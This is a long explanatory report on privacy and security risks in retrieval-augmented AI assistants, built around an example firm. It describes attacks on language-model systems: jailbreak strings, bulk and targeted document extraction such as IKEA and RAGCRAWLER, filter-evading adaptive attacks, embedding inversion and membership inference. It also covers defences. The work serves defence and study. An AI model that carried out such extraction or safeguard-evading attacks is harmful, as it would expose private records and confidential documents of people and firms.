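Answers were also more harmful on average when the model fetched the page and answered in one step (2.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5) than when it fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards (2.44).

Retrieval did make one kind of attack harder. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it had refused. Most of the strings stopped working when the model was also given retrieved documents. Strings designed for use with documents worked better, but adding one to a question changed which documents the search returned, which weakened the attack.

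Most of these tests used small or older models, and results vary widely between models, so a firm cannot assume that its own system has the same problem. It also cannot rely on safety results for the model alone, so it should test the complete system with its own documents and instructions. This matters most for public chatbots and for firms whose files describe dangerous chemicals or security arrangements. For an assistant that answers staff questions about train tickets, leaks and false documents are the greater risks.

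### What a trained model can reveal

Training a model on private documents removes the need for a searchable collection, but the model may memorise the text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed this with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They gave it the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training examples, and in 213 cases its continuation was close to the original text.

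Those emails were in the model's original training data. Fine-tuning can also cause memorisation, and the amount depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which training only a model's output layer led to more memorisation than training small added modules, an approach related to LoRA. They also cite a 2023 study that found dialogue and summarisation tasks particularly vulnerable. The example firm can't work out from either finding how much of its own text a model would repeat. To measure that, it would have to give its trained model the beginnings of some training passages and count how often the model reproduces the rest.

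If the firm trains a model on its data, it should expect a conflict between usefulness and privacy. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation grew with model size and with the number of times a text appeared in the training data. The most successful ways of teaching a model a small collection restate each fact many times. Training succeeds only if the model can output those facts, and it may then output them for anyone who asks, even if it never repeats a sentence word for word.

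Retrieval can reduce leaks of memorised training data. When Zeng and colleagues sent GPT-Neo 5,000 prompts designed to elicit personal details, it revealed 245 email addresses from its training data. When the prompts also included Wikipedia passages, it revealed two. They suggest that the model relied more on the passages and less on its memory.

Khaderi and colleagues tested whether the protection lasts through a conversation. They held ten-turn conversations with three models trained on the Enron emails and counted the real email addresses and phone numbers each model revealed, ignoring any already in the prompt. In some conversations the software sent all earlier turns to the model with each new question, as most chatbots do, and in others it cleared them.

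| Details revealed per conversation | GPT-J-6B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History cleared, no retrieval | 0.51 | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| History cleared, retrieval | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| History kept, no retrieval | 0.91 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| History kept, retrieval | 0.64 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leaks by 74% to 83% when the software cleared the conversation history, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept it. Keeping even one previous turn removed most of the benefit.

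Much of the protection seems to come from having more text in the prompt, whatever the text is about. With the history cleared, random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction. Zeng and colleagues had tried 50 tokens of random noise, much less text than a pair of retrieved passages, and the number of email addresses fell only to 62.

All these models are old and had little or no training as chat assistants, so the rates themselves do not apply to current products. The benefit is also limited, because retrieval protects the example firm's own secrets in this way only if the firm has also trained the model on them. If the firm uses a ready-made model, its documents were never in the training data, and the memorised details belong to other people. Retrieval also puts text from the firm's collection directly into prompts, where a different kind of attack can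 reach it.

### Deletion, accuracy and purpose

Data-protection law is another reason to prefer retrieval. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have an organisation correct or delete data about them. DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, explains how the regulation applies to RAG in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The guidance mainly covers organisations that run the whole system on their own computers.

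If a former employee asks the example firm to delete their personal data, the firm can find the relevant documents in its retrieval system and remove them, along with their chunks and embeddings. DSK notes that these are ordinary database entries, so an organisation can also delete them automatically when a retention period ends. The firm must also check for copies, because any records it keeps of retrieved chunks to trace wrong answers may contain the same data.

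A trained model has no separate record of the former employee that the firm could delete. According to DSK, deleting data from a language model remains a problem, and people's rights over data inside models are largely unresolved in practice. The firm could discard its trained weights and train the original model again without the documents. This is feasible if those weights are a small LoRA file, but the firm would also have to find every synthetic text based on the documents, and repeat the work for each new request.

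A firm can also restrict parts of a retrieval collection to particular roles, for example by letting only the personnel department search personnel files. DSK notes that nobody can set such limits inside a language model. It concludes that, if an organisation meets the legal requirements, a retrieval system can process even especially sensitive data, such as health records, because the data do not stay in the model permanently.

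DSK is cautiously positive about retrieval's effect on accuracy. Retrieval can reduce false statements about people, and an organisation can correct wrong documents. But the organisation must regularly check that its documents are current and complete, and the model may still rely on its training when the documents contradict it. DSK suggests instructing the model to answer only from the sources. It is sceptical about adding web search, because an organisation can seldom check adequately whether the results are accurate and whether it may lawfully use them.

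The GDPR also requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specific purpose and generally to use it only for that purpose. Retrieval can help with this if each employee has a role that matches the task. Someone who handles payroll and organises training courses, for example, should search different documents for each task. DSK asks organisations to consider whether making a document searchable by meaning still serves the purpose for which they collected it. For example, a complaint a customer sent to get a refund may not belong in a general staff assistant.

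A less obvious danger to this principle is that the model may combine a name in a retrieved document with something it learned about that person in training. The answer may not show this, and the citations will not, because they identify only the retrieved source. DSK therefore wants organisations to look for effective safeguards while they are still designing the system. One simple measure is to remove or anonymise unneeded personal details before indexing the documents.

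According to DSK, if a developer broke the law when it trained a model, adding retrieval does not make that training lawful. The firm using retrieval also needs its own legal basis for embedding and storing personal data, even if nobody ever queries the data.

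## How do documents reach people who should not see them?

A private document can reach the wrong employee without an attack if the index ignores the permissions on the original files, if those permissions are too broad, or if copies of the text end up somewhere unprotected. The main remedy is to store each document's permissions with its chunks and remove forbidden chunks before the retriever picks its top five. This filtering doesn't protect against someone who can copy the index itself, because an embedding can reveal much of the text it represents.

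### An index built with one powerful account

Suppose the example firm keeps its salary list in a folder that only three people in the personnel department can open. To build the index, an administrator gives the software an account that can read all 400 documents. The software copies the salary list into six chunks and embeds them. The folder's restrictions still protect the file, but they don't apply to the copies in the index.

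A warehouse worker then asks, "What do team leaders earn here?" The retriever compares the question with all 2,000 chunks and ranks a chunk from the salary list first. The software puts that chunk in the prompt, and the model answers with the figures and a link to the source. If the worker clicks the link, the file server will refuse to open the file, but the worker already has the figures.

The search ran without malfunctioning, but with the administrator's rights instead of the worker's. Telling the model not to discuss salaries is a weak fix, because the figures are still in its prompt and it may disclose them anyway. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) write in *SD-RAG* that most existing approaches overlook the risk of passing access-controlled text straight to the model. Keeping that text out of the prompt is safer.

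### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, is designed to respect permissions. It draws on the web and on information in Microsoft's apps that the user already has permission to see, according to NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, guidance for health and care organisations. This protects a document only if its permissions are set correctly.

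A manager might share the salary list with everyone at a firm so that one colleague can open it. This may do no harm for years if nobody else knows where the file is. Once the firm installs an assistant that searches by meaning, any question about pay can bring up the list. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering" and recalls the AI searching across SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing shared documents.

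Bodea and colleagues describe two common causes. Many organisations manage access to shared drives by hand, which leads to mistakes, and some let employees open every stored document. People also put personal details in files without knowing the files will later be indexed. Researchers have concentrated on removing such details and paid much less attention to employees seeing documents they shouldn't.

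The example firm has only 400 documents, so it should check who can open each one before switching the system on. At one minute per document, the review takes less than seven hours.

Permissions can also go out of date. If the software copies them into the index every Sunday night, a personnel officer who moves to the sales department on Monday could still query the salary list for almost a week. One solution is to store the name of a group, such as "personnel department", with each chunk and look up the employee's current groups whenever they ask a question. The officer then loses access as soon as the firm updates its staff directory. The software should still update the index immediately when someone changes the permissions on the file itself.

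### Confidentiality labels and the Copilot fault

As another safeguard, some organisations label sensitive documents as confidential and set a rule that stops the AI assistant from processing them, even for people who are allowed to read them.

This safeguard failed in Copilot in early 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Copilot Chat was processing confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite rules meant to prevent it. The fault was first identified on January 21. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and deployed a fix.

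Accounts of the harm differ. The OECD incident record *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches, but its summary is AI-generated. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft says the users wrote the affected emails themselves and nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. TechRadar notes that whole threads, including incoming messages, were presumably affected. If Microsoft's account is right, Copilot processed emails that its customers' rules barred it from processing, but did not show anyone a colleague's private mail.

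Even without such a fault, a label has no effect unless a rule refers to it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators to check that one does, and adds that citations and file titles can still leak after a rule blocks a file's contents. A title such as "Redundancies, March 2027" reveals the most important fact. Users can also get around the block by uploading a file with their prompt.

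Rules based on labels also miss sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control that keeps such files out of answers from its Cowork assistant, with release estimated for January 2027.

### Filtering before or after ranking

A permission-aware retriever can remove forbidden chunks before it ranks the rest, or it can pick the top five chunks and then remove those the user may not read. The choice affects the quality of the answer and what it reveals.

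Suppose the warehouse worker asks, "What is the pay range for a team leader?" These are the nine best matches in the whole collection:

| Rank | Chunk | May the worker read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary list, warehouse | No |
| 2 | Salary list, drivers | No |
| 3 | Minutes of the pay review | No |
| 4 | Guide to paydays | Yes |
| 5 | Salary list, office | No |
| 6 | Staff handbook, overtime | Yes |
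| 7 | Job advertisement for a team leader | Yes |
| 8 | Staff handbook, pensions | Yes |
| 9 | Travel policy, allowances | Yes |

If the software picks the top five chunks and then filters them, only the guide to paydays is left, which doesn't answer the question. If it filters first, the model receives chunks 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The job advertisement gives the pay range, which the firm has already made public.

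Filtering chunks after retrieval works worst for people with few permissions. If a user may read a share s of the chunks that match a question, and permissions are spread at random among them, an average of 5s of the five retrieved chunks remain after filtering. The chance that none remain is (1 − s)⁵. When s is 0.2, one chunk remains on average, and 33% of questions are left with none.

A small firm can also rank all 2,000 chunks, remove the forbidden ones and then keep the best five. With embedding search this gives the same result as filtering first, because a chunk's similarity to the question doesn't depend on the other chunks. Either order works as long as the software applies the filter before it cuts the list to five.

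Filtering results after the search can also reveal that a document exists. From a message such as "four results hidden", the worker learns that the firm has four restricted passages about team leaders' pay. By repeating the search with different names, the worker could find out which colleagues appear in disciplinary files.

A refusal can itself reveal private information. *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for hospitals, which Xu and colleagues call AC-RAG. It searches first and then checks each result against a separate database of permissions. In the reported tests, which used 40 invented patient profiles, some users could read every profile and others only a few, and the system followed these permissions. But when a restricted user asked about a patient called Lisa Nguyen, the system replied that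 it had no access to her treatment plan and named a user who did. This reply confirms that she is a patient, unless the system says the same about people who aren't. It would be safer to reply "I found nothing about this in the documents available to you" whether a file is missing or forbidden.

The other weakness of filtering after the search is that it can remove every result, even when a document the user may read contains an answer. The test was too small and simple to reveal this. Most of its questions named one or two patients, so the search could go straight to their profiles. Suppose a user who may read three of the 40 profiles asks which patients take a certain drug, and the five best matches come from five different patients, effectively at random. All five would be forbidden 66% of the time. In *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, Chen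 and Taipalus (2025) later worked on enforcing access through metadata, which is information stored with a document, such as its owner or department.

Keyword search can leak a little information about forbidden documents even with a filter, because BM25 weights a word by how many chunks contain it. Suppose the worker may read 1,500 of the 2,000 chunks, and "redundancy" occurs in one permitted chunk and 40 forbidden ones. Its weight is 6.91 if the software counts only the permitted chunks and 3.85 if it counts all of them. A worker who could see the scores might infer that the word is common in documents they can't open. The firm can prevent this by not displaying scores.

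Permission checks should be ordinary database lookups. If a firm has already recorded who may read a file, a program can look up the answer without guessing. *ARBITER* (2025) presents an AI-driven filter that was 85% accurate at filtering queries. The paper describes this as close to traditional role-based systems, but it means the filter got 15 in every 100 decisions wrong.

Putting the whole collection in the prompt makes permissions harder to manage, because the software would need a separate prompt and cached copy for each group of employees with different access rights.

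### Links that lead around the filter

A system can filter its first search correctly and still expose restricted documents if it then adds more documents to the results. Some systems use a knowledge graph, a network that connects each chunk to the people, suppliers and projects it mentions. After an ordinary search, the software looks up the names in the retrieved chunks and adds other chunks that mention them. This can help with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

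Suppose the warehouse worker asks how to book a delivery with a haulier called Norbury. The filtered search finds the delivery guide, which the worker is allowed to read. The software then uses the name Norbury to find a confidential letter about a legal dispute with the same company. If it checks permissions only during the first search, the letter goes into the prompt.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens with ordinary questions and no planted documents. Each collection was divided into groups, and a user should see only items from their own group, up to a certain level of sensitivity. In the table, an item is a chunk or a name that the system retrieved.

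| Collection | Names shared between groups | Questions with a leak | Items leaked per question | Items retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented business documents, four groups | 40 | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 |
| 50,000 Enron emails, five departments | 19 | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 |
| 887 sections of annual reports, four industries | 13 | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 |

Filtered embedding search alone leaked nothing from any of the three collections. All the leaks came from following links.

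These rates overstate the harm, because Thornton counted any chunk from another group as a leak, even a public one. In the Enron collection, 92% of the emails were labeled public, so many of the leaked items were probably routine messages. Leaked text also didn't always affect the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how much leaked names appeared in answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32 on the invented documents and 0.13 on the Enron emails. No model tested scored above 0.072 on the equivalent measure for leaked facts.

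When Thornton generated a collection with no deliberately shared names, 93% of questions designed to provoke leaks still did so. The software that extracts names also picked up dates, sums of money and general business terms, which connected unrelated documents. A better embedding model raised the leak rate for ordinary questions from 95.4% to 99.4%, because the chunks it found were more relevant and contained more names to follow.

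Checking permissions again on everything the graph added stopped all the leaks in all three collections and took less than a millisecond longer. But it also removed useful material. The check rejected all names because they belonged to no particular group, and permitted items per question in the invented collection fell from 94 to 56. Thornton accepts the criticism that this amounts to disabling links through names. A more precise check would let the software follow a shared name and test only the chunks it reaches, but Thornton left this for future work.

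In agentic search, too, every search the model runs and every file it opens should use the access rights of the person who asked the question.

### Caches, logs and shared indexes

A system can also leak an answer that it produced correctly for someone else. To save money, some systems store answers and reuse them when another user asks the same or a very similar question. If the personnel manager asks what team leaders earn, the software may store the answer and give it to the warehouse worker an hour later. The software doesn't search again, so the permission filter never runs. To prevent this, the software should reuse an answer only for people with the same permissions, and discard it when a document or permission changes.

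Logs create a similar problem. If a firm's log for tracing wrong answers contains the full text of the retrieved chunks, it is another copy of the salary list, perhaps one that every software developer can read. The firm could record only each chunk's number and look up the text when it investigates a complaint. It should also restrict access to the questions, since "How do I report my manager for harassment?" is sensitive whatever the answer. Bodea and colleagues warn that stored questions and answers can resurface in later conversations, including those of other users. They found few protections that consider what a particular user is entitled to know.

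A mistake can do more harm when customers share an index. A software supplier might keep 100 firms' chunks in one database and attach a customer number to each chunk. Every search must then filter for the right number. If a programmer forgets the filter in one function, a customer could receive a competitor's contracts. A separate index for each customer limits the damage from such a mistake. The example firm's embeddings take only about two megabytes, so it can reasonably ask a supplier for its own index.

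### What stored embeddings reveal

Someone who can copy the database can get the documents without querying the system. Bodea and colleagues warn that weak passwords or wrong settings can expose both the embeddings and the chunks, and they describe this risk as overlooked. Many systems store the text beside its embedding, so a thief can read it directly. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting this stored text.

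Storing only the embeddings with a cloud company, and the text elsewhere, would not necessarily protect the documents. People can't read an embedding directly, but it has room for a lot of information. An embedding of 256 numbers takes up 1,024 bytes, and a chunk of 300 English tokens is about 1,200 characters, or roughly 1,200 bytes.

To reconstruct a text by embedding inversion, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

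cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen embedding and φ(x) is the embedding of the guessed text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to improve its guesses step by step. It writes a first guess, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses the difference to write a better guess. This recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and the method could also recover patients' full names from clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages, so an attacker would probably not get every word of a 300-token chunk. But a name and a salary can be damaging without the rest.

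This attack requires the stolen embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding model on other texts. Many firms use a public model, so the second condition is easy to meet. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an attacker who doesn't know the model can classify documents and infer some of their contents. Different models arrange texts in broadly similar patterns, so software can learn to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same text in both. The software needs many embeddings to learn the pattern, so an index of 2,000 may be harder to attack this way.

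### Protecting embeddings, and what it costs

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup and doesn't affect search results. But the server usually has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them with a question, so a dishonest administrator at the host could still copy them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted, but far more slowly. According to *SecureRAG* (Bassit and Boddeti, 2025), this method is secure but does not control which users may see which documents.

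Adding random noise to each embedding makes the original text harder to reconstruct, but also makes the ranking less reliable. Suppose the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the 256 numbers, and the embeddings of the question and the original chunk both have length 1. The noise moves the chunk's embedding by about σ√256 = 16σ, but changes its dot product with the question by only about σ. The noise therefore disturbs an attacker's attempt to recover exact wording much more than it disturbs the ranking.

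How much the noise harms retrieval depends on how close the competing chunks' scores are. If the right chunk scores 0.02 higher than a wrong one, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reverses their order about 8% of the time, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 does so 39% of the time. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise could greatly weaken their attack with little harm to retrieval, but an attacker who expects noise could train for it. *SecureRAG* argues that differential privacy, a formal way of using noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, lowers accuracy and still leaves embeddings open to inversion.

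Distance-preserving encryption disguises the embeddings without changing how similar they are. Xu and colleagues list ppRAG as a system that uses it. A simple version rearranges the numbers and changes some of their signs according to a secret rule. In the earlier example, the question's embedding was (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) and chunk A's was (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). If the rule turns (a, b, c) into (c, −a, b), the embeddings become (0.0, −0.8, 0.6) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.5). Their dot product is still 1.02, so the search returns the same chunks.

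This simple version does not reduce retrieval quality, but it is weak. The host can still see which chunks resemble one another. An attacker who knows the original and disguised embeddings of enough chunks can also work out the rule. For any secret rotation of 256 numbers, 256 suitable chunks are enough. In the example firm, about 52 documents contain that many chunks, and a long-serving employee could easily have read them.

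Xu and colleagues conclude that protections of this kind commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. They note that studies measure leaks in incompatible units, so there is no reliable general figure for how much protection comes with a given loss of quality. The example firm can avoid most of the trade-off because its index is small enough to search on a computer it controls. It should encrypt the disk and backups, and give access to the index only to people who may read every document in it.

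## Can someone recover the documents by asking questions?

A user can recover part of a private collection by asking questions and saving the answers, even if the permission filter works and nobody has copied the index. In tests, recovering nearly all of a collection has taken well over a thousand questions, even when the collection was small. Much smaller leaks can still do harm, because one answer can reveal a salary, and ten can reveal that someone is a patient at a particular clinic.

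Suppose the example firm puts its assistant on its website so that customers can ask about deliveries and refunds. The assistant searches the same 2,000 chunks that the staff use, but customers should see only its answers, not the documents themselves. A competitor opens an ordinary customer account to try to get the pricing rules, the supplier contracts and anything else the assistant can find.

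### Getting a chunk retrieved, then getting it repeated

In an extraction attack, the attacker has to make the retriever pick a chunk and then make the model reveal what it contains. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured these two steps separately and found that the total leak is close to their product:

leak ≈ A × T

A is the number of different chunks the attacker's questions retrieve, as a share of the maximum that many questions could retrieve. T is the share of questions for which the model reproduces retrieved text. In one test against GPT-5.1, A was 87.0% and T was 84.5%. Multiplying them gives 73.5%, compared with a measured leak of 69.5%.

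In a targeted attack, the attacker knows what to look for, such as the discount the firm gives one large customer. They ask about that customer and request the source text. Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that this method could extract private records from retrieval systems. Such details can also be revealed by accident. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy*, someone asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes details from one patient's file.

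In bulk extraction, the attacker tries to get as much of the collection as possible without knowing what it contains. *Scalable Data Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a short version of the 2024 paper *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, reports that bulk extraction worked on a wide range of models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5, and that larger models were easier to exploit. The attack relies on a model's tendency to follow instructions, which developers have worked hard to improve. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.58) between models' scores on a test of instruction-following and how often they leaked.

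The table gives some of their results on Enron emails. Each attack used 200 questions, and the figures are shares of the maximum number of chunks that 200 questions could return.

| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| Bulk extraction, with newly written questions | 69.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Pirates of the RAG, which follows keywords from earlier answers | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
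| RAG-Thief, which continues from text already recovered | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |
| IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions | 23.2% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

These scores are percentages of the most chunks the questions could return, not of the whole collection. In the example firm, 200 questions at five chunks each could return at most 1,000 chunks, so a score of 70% would mean 700 chunks, or 35% of the 2,000 in the collection.

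The best attack on one model can fail almost completely on another. Zeng and colleagues' request very rarely worked on DeepSeek-V3, but RAG-Thief recovered more from that model than from any other in the table. A firm that tries one attack on its own system and recovers nothing therefore has very little evidence that other attacks would fail.

Zhang and colleagues also found that systems whose answers followed the retrieved passages more closely tended to leak more. This is awkward because a firm wants its assistant to rely on the documents.

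### Questions that look ordinary

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called IKEA, which avoids asking the system to copy out documents because such requests are easy to recognise. The attacker needs to know only the general subject of the collection. Software writes natural questions about related concepts, records which ones got useful answers, and moves on to nearby subjects it hasn't covered yet. At the example firm, it might ask what happens when a courier loses a parcel, then who pays for the replacement. Each answer paraphrases a few chunks, and the attacker assembles the paraphrases into their own collection.

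Wang and colleagues report that the IKEA attack extracted over 91% of text chunks, with a 96% success rate, while evading filters on both questions and answers. The 91% may be the share of retrieved chunks that the attacker had not seen before. It can hardly be the share of the whole collection in every test, because one dataset has 112,000 medical conversations, and extracting 91% of them at four per question would take more than 25,000 questions.

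Other researchers have had less success with IKEA. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, which Xu and colleagues call KE-Bench, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against four defences under the same conditions. Averaged over four collections, 24.5% of the passages IKEA retrieved were new, compared with 60.9% for DGEA, an attack that writes strings of words whose embeddings are far from those of anything already recovered.

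DGEA has two weaknesses that IKEA lacks. It works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the firm, and its strings are not natural language, so they don't closely resemble anything in the collection. When the system ignored passages below a minimum similarity, DGEA's share fell to 24.0%. IKEA's rose to 31.3%, though the rise may be partly because the measure counts only passages that the system returned.

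IKEA recovers facts but little of the original wording. On a collection of Vietnamese medical questions and answers, the answers it obtained had a 2% word-for-word overlap with the retrieved text, compared with 99% for DGEA. The low overlap would protect a novel better than a price list, since a competitor who learns that orders over 500 units get 12% off doesn't need the firm's exact sentence.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, took the approach further with an attack called RAGCRAWLER. It builds a map of the people, products and problems mentioned in the answers, and asks about the gaps. If the map shows a remedy for two faults but none for a third, the next question asks how to fix the third. The aim is to maximise

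coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / |D|

where D is the collection, D(q₁) is the set of documents retrieved for the first question, and B is the number of questions the attacker can ask. The sign ∪ combines the sets, so a document counts once however often the system retrieves it. Returns therefore diminish: the more the attacker has, the fewer new documents any given question can be expected to add. Yao and colleagues proved that always choosing the question with the highest expected gain achieves, on average, at least 63% of the coverage of the best possible strategy. A real attacker can't see what the system retrieved and has to estimate the gain, so the guarantee does not apply to RAGCRAWLER itself.

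Yao and colleagues tested RAGCRAWLER on four collections and four models, with 1,000 questions each time. On average, it covered 66.8% of the documents, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. RAG-Thief got nothing from GPT-4o mini, while RAGCRAWLER covered between 46.5% and 79.9% of each collection with the same model. The attacker's own computing cost at most 53 cents per collection. However, coverage overstates the theft because it counts every document the system retrieves, even if the answer uses only one sentence from it. When the researchers built a copy of the assistant from the stolen answers, it could answer only 38% to 53% of test questions.

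### Is a small collection easier to empty?

If every question retrieved five of the firm's 2,000 chunks at random, the expected coverage after q questions would be

1 − (1 − 5/2000)^q

The probability that a given chunk has not been retrieved is 0.9975 after one question and 0.9975^q after q questions. Retrieving half the collection would take about 277 questions, and retrieving 90% would take about 920. The last few chunks take much longer, and after about 3,040 questions one chunk would still be missing on average. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the size of the collection divided by the number of chunks retrieved per question. A collection of 20,000 chunks would take about ten times as many questions, so in this simple model a small collection is easier to extract.

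Related questions retrieve the same popular chunks, and a chunk with unusual content may match no question an outsider thinks to ask, so real questions don't retrieve chunks at random. Yao and colleagues' collections each had 1,000 documents, and their system retrieved ten at a time, so the same formula applies. The table compares random retrieval with RAGCRAWLER's results when it attacked a system using Llama 3.1 8B.

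| Questions needed to cover | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval (calculated) | 69 | 120 | 229 |
| Nutrition and medicine | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
| Conversations with doctors | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| Scientific papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| Research on COVID-19 | 1,107 | 4,040 | more than 5,000 |

RAGCRAWLER needed 8 to 15 times as many questions as random retrieval to cover 90% of the documents in three of the collections, and never reached 90% in the fourth. If the same ratios held for the example firm, a competitor would need about 800 to 4,400 questions to cover half the collection and at least 7,000 to cover 90%. The COVID-19 papers may have been hardest because they are all about one disease, so many of them match the same questions. A firm's documents cover more varied subjects, which could make them easier to retrieve individually.

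Retrieving more chunks per question speeds up the attack. On the COVID-19 papers, coverage after 1,000 questions rose from about 28% with five documents per question to over 60% with 20. Going from five chunks to 20 can improve answers, but it would cut the example firm's theoretical 920 questions to about 230. That may be acceptable for an assistant that only staff can use. For one on a public website, the firm should keep the number of chunks low and, above all, give the assistant a separate collection of documents that customers may read, because an attacker can't extract a contract that isn't in the collection.

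### Finding out whether a document is there

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or knows a lot about it, and wants to find out whether it is in the collection. This can be harmful even if the system never reveals any of the document's text. Suppose an addiction clinic offers an assistant that draws on patients' referral letters. An employer has seen a letter about one of its employees and suspects it was addressed to the clinic. If the letter is in the collection, the employee is almost certainly a patient.

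Xu and colleagues describe several ways to test this. S²MIA compares the document with text that the system generates. If the system has the document, its answer should resemble it more closely than if it relied on general knowledge. In the interrogation attack from *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks ordinary questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present, then counts how many the system gets right. Because no question asks for a copy, a filter that looks for such requests has little to detect.

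A few answers can add up to strong evidence. In an invented example, the employer asks ten yes-or-no questions about details in the letter. A system that has the letter answers each question correctly 90% of the time, while a system without it guesses and is right 50% of the time. The employer concludes that the letter is there if at least eight answers are right. This test detects the letter 93% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5.5% of the time when it is absent. With 20 questions and a threshold of 16 right answers, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.6%.

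The false-alarm rate matters more than overall accuracy when the attacker tests many people. Suppose an insurer has letters about 10,000 people, of whom 100 are patients at the clinic. The ten-question test is right about 95% of the time. It correctly flags 93 of the patients but also flags about 541 other people, so only 15% of the people flagged are patients. An employer who tests one employee, and already thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee is a patient, can be 94% sure after a positive result.

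A system that declines to guess reveals even more clearly whether it has the letter, because it answers only when it does. The clinic could tell the assistant not to discuss individuals, but it is safer to leave referral letters out of a collection meant for general questions. Xu and colleagues also list two defences, Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, that suppress the signals these attacks rely on.

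### Examples in the prompt can leak too

Few-shot examples, like retrieved chunks, are private text in the prompt. The example firm's complaint sorter puts the same ten labelled complaints in every prompt, so an attacker doesn't have to influence what is retrieved, and one successful request could reveal all ten. If the software searches several hundred labelled complaints for those most similar to the new one, the attacker needs many requests to recover them all, as with any other collection.

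The risk of leaking documents depends heavily on how much of the model's output the user can see. The complaint sorter needs to return only one of five category names, so the firm's software can discard anything else the model writes. One choice out of five carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, while a copied complaint contains thousands. If the firm used the same examples in a chatbot that writes free text, the model could quote them.

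Category names can still reveal something about the examples. If a complaint is identical to one of them, the model will probably be unusually confident about its category, so a system that displays probabilities could reveal that the complaint is in the prompt. The firm should show customers only the category, or nothing at all. It can also replace the real examples with ten fictional complaints that illustrate the same rules. Writing them takes about an hour, and the examples then contain no real customer's words.

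### Limits on questions and filters on answers

A daily limit on questions slows bulk extraction. At 50 questions a day, asking 7,000 would take 140 days from one account, or 28 days from five. The limit would rarely affect customers, though it could annoy an employee doing research. It gives almost no protection against membership inference or a targeted request, which may need only a few questions.

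Filters on incoming questions work well against obvious attacks but can fail against attacks designed to get around them. Zhang and colleagues had a model screen questions before they reached a system with financial documents. Screening cut leakage from 57.5% to 0.2% for bulk extraction and from 30.3% to 2.0% for RAG-Thief. Adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows which defence is in place, still recovered up to 59.6%. A similar filter flagged only 1.07% of RAGCRAWLER's questions.

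That low rate could still be useful if the firm counts flags by account. A thousand questions from one account would produce about 11 flags, which might stand out if ordinary customers almost never trigger the filter. Yao and colleagues argue that the harmful pattern exists only in the whole sequence of questions, and recommend research on defences that examine the sequence. There has been little such research so far. Xu and colleagues count only two defence studies, out of 56, that protect against leaks across many questions.

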